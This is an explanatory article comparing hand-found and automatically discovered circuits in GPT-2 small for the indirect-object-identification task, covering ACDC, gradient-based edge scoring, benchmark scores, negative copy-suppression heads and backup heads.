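# What Automated Circuit Discovery Adds to and Omits from Hand-Found Circuits

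## How manual and automated circuits are found and compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and much of it concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find a circuit in a language model by hand, researchers choose each experiment, trace the results back through the model and give every group of components a role. In automated discovery, an algorithm scores or removes components and connections and returns those that most affect a chosen measure, without interpreting them.

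Manual and automated methods often find different circuits for the same model and task. The algorithm may include a component that has no role in the manual account (an extra component) or leave out one that the account names (an omitted component). These disagreements matter because researchers have used manual circuits as the reference for judging new algorithms. If a manual circuit contains mistakes, an algorithm that corrects them gets a lower score. Most of the evidence comes from small models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

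### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head assigns weights to earlier positions and copies a transformed version of their information to the current position. An MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

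Since components only ever add to the stream, the input to any component v is a sum:

input(v) = embedding + the outputs of all components that come before v

The embedding is the model's initial encoding of the text. Each term in the sum is an edge of the graph, connecting one component's output to a later component's input. Head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1, both counted from zero) can therefore feed a head in layer 11 directly. Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other because they all read the stream at the same time. The MLP layer reads it just after them.

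The graph has one node for the embedding, 144 for the heads, 12 for the MLP layers and one for the output, with 11,611 edges between them. A finer version has 32,923 edges because it splits each head's input into the query (used to search for relevant positions), the key (what the query is matched against at each position) and the value (the information the head copies). In either version, a researcher can change what head 9.9 receives from head 8.6 without changing what other components receive from 8.6.

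### The manual circuit for the IOI task

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI). One way to solve it is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

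The main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a value of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the correct name higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

To learn which components produce this difference, researchers disable some of them and measure the effect, a method called ablation that has three common forms. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, because later components may rely on the average value of that output, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies across those prompts. Resample ablation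 replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, usually a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs. For IOI, the corrupted prompt usually has three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so no answer is correct. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over three-name prompts like this one separately for each sentence template.

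Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output using a technique they named path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver with the head's value on a three-name prompt, held the other heads fixed, and recorded the change in logit difference. With the output as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as receivers, which led them to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Further steps led to heads that detect the repeated name. At each stage they also looked at where the heads attend and what the heads write to the residual stream, and named each group accordingly.

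Wang and colleagues ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added to the circuit the eight of these other heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They described this choice as arbitrary, so manual circuits, like automated ones, involve thresholds that someone has to choose.

The result contains 26 heads in seven classes. In the class names, "S" stands for the subject, here "John".

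| Class | Heads | Role in the manual account |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
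| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over, at least partly, when the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

The total includes heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less distinct than those of the other heads in their classes. Wang and colleagues labelled these three "fuzzy", and without them the circuit has 23 heads. They also assigned each head to particular token positions, and they left out the MLP layers because they studied only attention heads.

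Faithfulness is one of two tests of how far such a circuit can be trusted. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A faithful circuit has a small gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) and F(C) are the average logit differences of the model M and the circuit C. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, and the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

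A faithful circuit can still lack parts that the model uses. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the task alone, a circuit with only one of them would pass the faithfulness test. Completeness is the stricter requirement that the circuit contain every component the model uses for the task, including redundant ones. Researchers test it by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small for every K. In the example, removing the circuit's only mechanism from both would produce a large gap, because the circuit would fail at the task while the model could still do it with the other mechanism.

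Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads in this way, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes produced small gaps. A search that picked heads one by one to maximize the gap produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the reference circuit failed the hardest of their tests. They also tried a reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit. There is therefore little reason to expect an algorithm that selects only for faithfulness to return all 26 heads.

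### Automated search with ACDC

The backward search is well suited to automation. In *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the IOI circuit, described a prototype that grew a circuit from the output by adding connections whose replacement changed the logit difference enough to pass a threshold. With the threshold at 7%, it found Name Mover Heads, the S-Inhibition head 8.6 and the connection from the Previous Token head 4.11 to the Induction head 5.5.

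The published algorithm works the other way round and prunes the full graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, named it ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It normally measures a circuit by KL divergence, a non-negative number that expresses how far the circuit's output distribution lies from the full model's. For a single prompt, with G as the full model and H as the circuit, it is

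D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) · log [ p_G(t) / p_H(t) ]

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and p_G(t) and p_H(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to that token. ACDC averages this over the prompts. A value of zero means that the two distributions are identical.

The choice of measure affects which circuits score well. Logit difference compares the logits of only two names, and a circuit can score higher on it than the full model does. In early experiments, Conmy and colleagues used another search method to maximise logit difference, and it returned subgraphs that scored as high as 20 but did not resemble the IOI circuit. KL divergence prevents this because the best possible score is an exact match with the model's output.

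ACDC proceeds as follows:

1. The user chooses the prompts, the corrupted prompts, the form of the graph and a threshold τ. The circuit H starts out as the full graph.
2. The algorithm sorts the nodes so that it visits the output first and works back towards the input.
3. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time. It ablates an edge by passing along it the value from the corrupted prompt.
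4. It compares the KL divergence with and without the edge. If removal raises the divergence by less than τ, the edge stays out. Otherwise the algorithm puts it back.
5. After the last node, whatever edges remain form the circuit. Edges that lie on no path from input to output drop out as well.

In an invented example, the current divergence is 0.20, and removing the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 would raise it to 0.24, an increase of 0.04. The edge is removed if τ is 0.05 and kept if τ is 0.03.

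The threshold τ limits the damage from each removal but sets no useful limit on the total, so the effects of thousands of small removals can add up. In the notes on the prototype, Conmy gives the example of five heads that each add 1 to an output. With a threshold of 2, the search finds none of them, although together they produce the whole output. The order of the tests can also change the result, because ACDC tests each edge in a graph from which it has already removed others. Conmy and colleagues report that the order in which ACDC visits the edges into a node sometimes affected their results. On one task, they got better circuits by visiting each layer's heads in increasing numerical order.

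ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, which makes it slow on large graphs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other families of methods that avoid this. Gradient scoring uses the model's gradients to estimate how much ablating each edge would change the measure, for all edges at once, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. Mask learning gives each component or edge an adjustable weight between its normal and its ablated value, and trains these weights to preserve the model's output with as few parts as possible. The older methods still serve as reference points. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates the manual IOI circuit alongside one from ACDC and one from a gradient method.

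### Counting the disagreement

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task at several thresholds, and the number of disagreements with the manual circuit depended on the threshold. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all of which belong to the manual circuit. It added no heads but omitted 17, so it recovered only about a third of the manual circuit's heads.

Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves in the appendix about which nine heads these were. In one passage they list Previous Token Heads, S-Inhibition Heads and Name Mover Heads among the nine. In another they write that the circuit lacks both the Negative Name Mover Heads and the Previous Token Heads. The caption of the circuit's figure establishes only that every recovered head belongs to the manual circuit. The head counts support the first passage, since the three classes have two, four and three heads. But in the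 manual account Previous Token Heads act through Induction Heads, which a circuit made up of just those three classes would lack. Conmy and colleagues also describe an intermediate run at τ = 0.03 in which Previous Token Heads do appear, which suggests they were absent before. The circuit omits 17 heads in either case, but it is unclear whether the two Previous Token Heads are among them.

At the lower threshold of τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of the 32,923 edges (about 1.3%) and omitted fewer of the heads found by hand. The circuit included Previous Token Heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which need a low threshold because they work against the correct answer. But it also included many heads absent from the manual account, such as 9.2 and 11.11, so Conmy and colleagues regard the result as far from optimal.

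These runs differ in more than the threshold. For the nine-head circuit, Conmy and colleagues treated each head as a single node, which let the search finish in eight minutes on one graphics processor. The figure of 32,923 is for the finer graph with separate queries, keys and values. Some of the difference between the two circuits may come from this change in how the graph represents heads.

Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads, while ACDC returns connections between individual heads and MLP layers. To compare the two by edges, Conmy and colleagues had to write out the manual circuit edge by edge. They linked every head in one class to every head in any class connected to it, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. The resulting reference circuit has 1,041 edges. ACDC's larger circuit, from the run at the lower threshold, looks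 too inclusive when compared by heads, but it has only 443 edges and so omits at least 598 reference edges, more than half of the total.

The 1,041 edges may not all belong in the reference circuit. Many were included because of the rule about linking whole classes, and no one had tested them individually. On Conmy and colleagues' prompts, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with the model's 4.11, and a KL divergence of 0.44 from the model.

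To compare algorithms over many thresholds, researchers usually plot these counts as a curve, with the share of reference edges that the algorithm finds against the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for random guessing. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) reported an area of 0.596 for ACDC across all of its test tasks, against 0.692 for Subnetwork Probing, a learned-mask method, and called the results relatively poor. They thought ACDC mattered more for the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and check it against known circuits. On most of the tasks, though, the known circuits had been found by hand, and any departure from them counts as the algorithm's error, whatever its cause.

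### Three readings of a disagreement

A head that appears in only one of the two circuits may indicate a flaw in the manual circuit, which either omits something the model uses or includes something irrelevant. This is a serious possibility for IOI, because the manual circuit failed a completeness test and the choice of backup heads was arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues also caution that the manual circuits they used as a reference are not fully reliable.

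Another test case was a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had traced by hand in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. At τ = 0.095, ACDC left out heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 of this manual circuit. Inspection showed that 0.2 and 0.4 were irrelevant on the prompts used, so ACDC was right to drop them.

Head 1.2 was missing from the first circuit for a different reason. Heimersheim and Janiak considered it a supporting head, useful but not essential, and ACDC recovered it once Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold τ to 0.005. Its absence was a method artifact, meaning a disagreement caused by the algorithm's score, threshold, search order or approximation. Counting the three omissions does not distinguish between their causes.

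Artifacts can also arise when a model can reach the same result by several routes and the algorithm selects only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and they varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs under the same condition. Yet edges that seemed specific to rare or common tokens also worked for tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model a shared core of edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If ACDC can return such different circuits for the same computation, a different list of edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism. The study compared only automated circuits, but the same caution applies when comparing them with manual ones.

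The third possibility is that neither analysis was mistaken, because they addressed different questions. For IOI, they differed in most of their methodological choices. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and Conmy and colleagues used 50 examples of a single template. The manual study replaced activations with averages, whereas ACDC replaced them with activations from individual corrupted prompts. The manual study measured the difference between the logits of two names, and ACDC measured the change in the whole output distribution. The manual circuit consists of heads at particular token positions, while ACDC treated a head as the same node at every position and also searched the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues also found the Backup Name Mover Heads only after ablating the three main Name Mover Heads together, a step that ACDC lacks.

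## Heads that lower the correct answer's score

Negative heads are heads whose output lowers the correct answer's score. The manual IOI circuit includes two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, but ACDC's nine-head circuit leaves both out. Many algorithms drop negative heads because of how they score a removal, so a head's absence from an automated circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### How the two heads came to light

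Wang and colleagues found both heads in the first step of their backward search, when patching either head's direct path to the output raised the logit difference. Both heads must therefore have been lowering it on the original prompts.

Wang and colleagues then examined what the heads write. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by a matrix that determines what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They converted the result into a score for every token and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass this check, and all three Name Mover Heads scored above 95%. For 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the matrix, so that a high score means the head lowers the score of the name it attends to. This negative copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.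 The two heads share the Name Mover name because they otherwise resemble Name Mover Heads.

Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge". Training penalizes a language model heavily for confident wrong predictions, so a head that reduces confidence could lower the average penalty even if it raises the penalty on prompts the model gets right.

### Searching for a high logit difference

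ACDC can use any cost for which lower values are better. It removes an edge from the circuit H if

cost(H without the edge) − cost(H) < τ

To search for a high logit difference instead of a low KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues use the logit difference with a minus sign in front. (An appendix to their paper gives the general rule with the two costs swapped, which would remove helpful edges and keep harmful ones. The order above follows the main algorithm.)

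In an invented example, the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5, and each head has a single edge for ACDC to test.

| Head removed | Logit difference afterwards | Change in cost | When ACDC removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful head | 2.5 | +1.0 | Only if τ is above 1.0 |
| Negative head | 4.3 | −0.8 | At every positive τ |

Under this rule, removing the negative head counts as an improvement. Lowering τ reduces the damage ACDC allows from each removal, but it cannot bring the negative head back because removing that head doesn't count as damage. Consistent with this, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC did not find the Negative Name Mover Heads at any threshold when logit difference was the measure.

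An obvious fix is to penalise any departure from the full model's logit difference, in either direction. In the example, removing the negative head from the full model changes the logit difference by 0.8, so ACDC would keep the head at any threshold up to 0.8. But the outcome depends on what the search has already removed. If earlier removals have lowered the circuit's logit difference to 2.7, removing the negative head raises it back to the full model's 3.5, so ACDC removes the head.

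Conmy and colleagues found this kind of matching unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the algorithm removed edges, compared with 3.55 for the IOI circuit. They also tried keeping every edge whose removal changed the logit difference by more than τ in either direction, regardless of the model's own logit difference. On the IOI task, this did even worse than maximising logit difference.

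### What KL divergence can detect

KL divergence is lowest when the circuit's output matches the model's, so any removal from the full model that changes the output increases the divergence, whether the removal makes the correct answer more or less likely.

Removing a negative head can produce too small a KL divergence for the head to be kept, because a probability already near 100% can't rise much. Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers in the example. A logit difference of 3.5 gives "Mary" a probability of 97.1%. Removing the helpful head lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and the probability to 92.4%, for a KL divergence of about 0.020. Removing the negative head raises the logit difference by 0.8 and the probability to 98.7%, for a KL divergence of about 0.007. A threshold of 0.01 therefore keeps the helpful head and drops the negative one, while a threshold of 0.005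 keeps both.

GPT-2 small chooses from its whole vocabulary and gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so the actual figures will differ. KL divergence has the same weakness as matching the logit difference. Once the search has removed some helpful edges, removing a negative head can reduce the divergence from the full model's output.

ACDC's two IOI runs fit this pattern, since only the run with the much lower threshold recovered the negative heads. Conmy and colleagues called for algorithms that find such components at higher thresholds.

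### Probability as a measure

Some researchers measure the probability of the correct answer instead of its logit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that this can hide negative heads even from researchers looking for effects in both directions.

Their experiments reversed the direction of ablation by running the model on a corrupted prompt, restoring one head's activation from the original prompt, and measuring how much the output changed. Restoring a negative head should make the correct name less likely. But when they corrupted prompts by swapping tokens for similar ones, the correct name's average probability was already down to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, however strongly the head wrote against the name. With this corruption, the other measures detected both heads 10.7 and 11.10,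 while probability missed 11.10.

Corrupting the prompt with random noise left the correct answer with an average probability of 0.13, so there was more room for a decrease. Zhang and Nanda concluded that probability, which unlike a logit cannot fall below zero, must fail to reveal negative components whenever corruption brings the correct answer's probability close to zero. They report a case in which measuring probability revealed neither head.

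### Signed and absolute rankings

Gradient methods score all the edges at once, so they avoid ACDC's dependence on the order of removals. They still have to decide what to do with negative scores. The basic method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u is u's output on the original prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input. If L is minus the logit difference, the score estimates how much corrupting the edge would lower the logit difference. Helpful edges get positive scores, and edges that carry a negative head's output to the logits get negative ones.

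To build a circuit of a given size, a researcher can rank edges by their signed scores or by their absolute scores and keep the top ones. If three edges score 1.0, 0.3 and −0.8, a two-edge circuit contains the first two under the signed ranking and the first and third under the absolute ranking. In a full graph with thousands of edges near zero, the signed ranking places the −0.8 edge below all of them, even though they have almost no effect.

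In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) chose the absolute ranking. They acknowledged that a signed ranking would produce circuits that do better at the task, but argued that the negative heads in the IOI task account for a significant part of the model's behaviour and so belong in its circuit. They also introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the original one. This lets it use KL divergence as the loss, which EAP can't do because it takes its gradient from the unaltered model on the original prompt, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

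An absolute ranking does not guarantee that the circuit will include the negative heads. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, the model completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges. EAP-IG tries to estimate the effect of patching each edge, yet circuits built from the measured effects did not reach that level. Hanna and colleagues warned that the EAP-IG circuit might perform so well because it lacks important negative heads.

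Conmy and colleagues' comparison of algorithms offers indirect evidence on whether it helps to ignore the sign. Besides ACDC and the learned-mask method Subnetwork Probing, they tested Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by the absolute value of a gradient-based estimate. The table gives the area under the curve for recovering the edges of the manual IOI circuit.

| Algorithm | With KL divergence | With logit difference |
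|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| HISP | 0.789 | 0.836 |

Only HISP did better with logit difference, as one would expect if the measure's sign hurt the other two methods' results. But negative heads can explain only part of the pattern, because they are just two of the 26 heads in the reference circuit. ACDC's area also fell from 0.853 to 0.461 when Conmy and colleagues made a similar change on another task, completing a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

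### Separate scores for helping and matching

The choice of ranking depends on what the circuit is for. In *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted the components that improve performance on a task, and others wanted every component with a strong effect on it. The benchmark has a separate score for each goal.

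Both scores start from the same ratio:

f(C) = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1, and one that overshoots it by half has f = 1.5. With C_k as the circuit that contains a share k of all edges, the scores are:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

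A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, so CPR rewards helpful components and is not capped at the model's own performance. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at zero, and it penalizes a circuit with f = 1.5 as much as one with f = 0.5. Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They build circuits from signed rankings for CPR and from absolute rankings for CMD.

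The results for GPT-2 small on the IOI task show how far apart the two goals are:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge separately | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling, a learned-mask method | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A CPR of 2.30 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits had more than twice the full model's effect on the logit difference. This was possible because the signed ranking adds every edge that lowers the correct answer's score last, including many unrelated to heads 10.7 and 11.10. The resulting circuits perform the IOI task well but describe GPT-2 small poorly. Uniform Gradient Sampling, which trains its mask to preserve the model's output, has a CPR close to 1.

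A circuit can have a low CMD without containing the negative heads, because omissions can cancel out. If a circuit omits one head that adds 0.8 to the logit difference and a negative head that subtracts 0.8, it has the same logit difference as the full model. Something similar may explain why Wang and colleagues' reduced circuit of 13 heads, none of them negative, came within 0.1 of the model. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure completeness. As a partial remedy, they trained a small transformer to implement a known IOI circuit and checked each method's edges against the correct ones. Patching each edge separately had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but on this model its area under the curve was 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it used fewer examples and tested each edge in isolation.

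CMD can also penalise a method for correctly identifying negative components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that negative components with large absolute scores enter the circuit early and lower f. A small circuit may then include the components that most oppose the correct answer but too few of the weaker edges that support it. A method that overlooked the negative components would get a better CMD at that size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still reports CMD for its tests on Llama 3.1.

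### Adjusting the share of negative edges

The objection applies to CMD combined with a purely absolute ranking, and the ranking is easy to change. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark's two scores. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), kept the edge scores from EAP-IG but changed how it used them to select edges.

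The positive-negative ratio reserves part of the circuit for helpful edges. With a ratio of 0.6 in a 100-edge circuit, the method first takes the 60 edges with the highest positive scores. It then fills the other 40 places with the remaining edges whose scores are largest in absolute value, so at most 40 edges can have negative scores.

They also tested whether the signs of the scores were stable. They drew ten random samples of the training prompts, with replacement, and scored the edges on each. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible average scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. Their filter keeps an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lies clearly on one side of zero.

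The next table compares both changes with the standard greedy selection on the validation data. The tasks are IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and the easier part of a set of school science questions (ARC).

| Model and task | CMD: greedy | CMD: with ratio | CMD: with filter | CPR: greedy | CPR: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
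| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

The ratio nearly halved CMD for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, but it helped in only three of the six cases. The filter improved CPR in all six but made CMD worse in four, in one case by a factor of eleven. An edge whose sign varies between samples can still affect the output, so discarding it may make the circuit match the model less closely.

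Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy selection with an optimisation that picks the set of edges with the best total score. Combined with the ratio, it improved CMD on the test data in four of six cases, mostly by small amounts. For each model and task, they used the ratio that scored best. Because the share of negative edges in such a circuit depends partly on this tuning, it doesn't measure how much of the model lowers the correct answer's score.

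### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

None of these scores explains why a model would contain a head that opposes the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for the reason outside the IOI task. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and found that its main role is a process they call copy suppression:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
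2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's score, which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

In the IOI task, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. The token it suppresses is the correct answer on every IOI prompt, so the task includes only cases in which copy suppression does harm.

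McDougall and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. They first used mean ablation to find the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total reduction in the model's loss. In a sample of them, 80% met criteria for all three steps.

They then analysed the head's weights. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token would place it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". Under this account, the head should also attend most strongly to the token the model is predicting, and its attention weights fitted this for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

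Finally, they removed everything from the head's direct contribution to the output except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model considered most likely to come next. They calculated how much of the head's effect survived as

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

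where D is the average KL divergence from the full model. The result was 76.9%.

This figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in loss instead of KL divergence, copy suppression explained only 45% of the effect. Parts of the same ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although head 10.7 had the highest result for the full version. It is less clear what triggers the head than what it writes. When they calculated its attention using only the direction that represents the predicted token, they recovered 25% of its effect. Adding related words and a fitted correction for each token raised this to 61%.

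Still, the evidence for a general role is strong. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which involve no names, 10.7 also lowered the score of the token that would continue the repetition, more than any other head in GPT-2 small did. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the same weight analysis identified two of the three most negative heads on the IOI task. The detailed figures are for 10.7 only, but McDougall and colleagues report that 11.10 suppresses copying too. Ablating 10.7 alone can make it look less important than it is, because 11.10 often takes over some of the suppression.

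### Hedging and copy suppression compared

Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging is compatible with some of these findings. Most heads concentrate the model's predictions, but head 10.7 spreads them out, and it stands out among all heads for reducing overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues list hedging as one possible reason negative heads form in training. Another is that early layers copy too readily and later heads learn to correct them. They note that better calibration could be a side effect of that correction, and leave the question open.

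A head that hedges in general would reduce confidence in any prediction that is too strong, whereas a copy suppression head can do this only if the predicted token has already appeared, because it works by attending to that earlier occurrence. IOI prompts cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the correct name is always both confidently predicted and already in the text.

The term "hedging" also suggests that the head deliberately trades accuracy on easy cases for safety on hard ones, whereas 10.7 seems to follow a simpler pattern that helps on average. McDougall and colleagues found that the head harmed almost as many predictions in ordinary text as it helped, even though it reduced the loss overall. Copy suppression is therefore the better-supported description of what 10.7 does, though reducing overconfidence may still explain why training produced it.

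### Whether negative heads belong in the circuit

The argument for leaving out 10.7 and 11.10 is that a circuit for IOI should explain how the model finds "Mary", and these heads contribute nothing to that. A smaller circuit without them can come very close to the model's logit difference. Head 10.7 also does the same thing throughout ordinary text, so one could argue that it is not an IOI mechanism at all.

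A head's general function is not a good reason to exclude it, because the same reasoning would exclude much of the rest of the circuit. Researchers knew of the general function of Induction Heads before the IOI study, yet the manual account includes them because GPT-2 small uses that function on IOI prompts. Head 10.7 likewise responds to the names in the prompt and changes the scores that decide the answer.

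The close match in logit difference is also a weaker argument than it appears, because it may depend on omissions that cancel out. Intervening on the model reveals these omissions. In the invented example, ablating the negative head raises the logit difference from 3.5 to 4.3. A circuit that lacks the head predicts no change, even if its own logit difference was exactly 3.5. It would also wrongly explain why the model is not more confident in "Mary".

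Someone who wants only the components that promote the correct answer can reasonably leave these heads out, and CPR and a signed ranking are the right tools for that. Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit containing everything the model uses for the task, and by that standard the omission of 10.7 and 11.10 is a method artifact. A search that maximises logit difference would drop both heads however strong their effect, and ACDC with KL divergence drops them unless the threshold is very low. The manual account was also incomplete, because it described the heads' role only for names. Researchers filled this gap by studying one head by hand on ordinary text, and no automated search had pointed to it.

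## Backup heads and other redundant components

Automated circuits also tend to lack the Backup Name Mover Heads, which make up eight of the 26 heads in the manual IOI circuit. Unlike negative heads, which can have a large effect that is harmful by some scores, backup heads have little effect while the rest of the model is intact, so an algorithm that tests components one at a time will usually drop them. Whether dropping them is a mistake depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

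### An ablation with little effect

Ablating the three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the ablated model to see which heads had replaced them. Heads that had previously made a small positive contribution were now the main contributors. Among the Negative Name Mover Heads, 11.10 lowered the logit difference less than before, and 10.7 now raised it.

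The size of the drop depends on the set-up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablation and found that the logit difference changed by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Ablating the Name Mover Heads and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues sorted the backup heads into four groups by their behaviour on IOI prompts:

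| Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Similar to Name Mover Heads |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the score of "John" |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and "writes negatively" |

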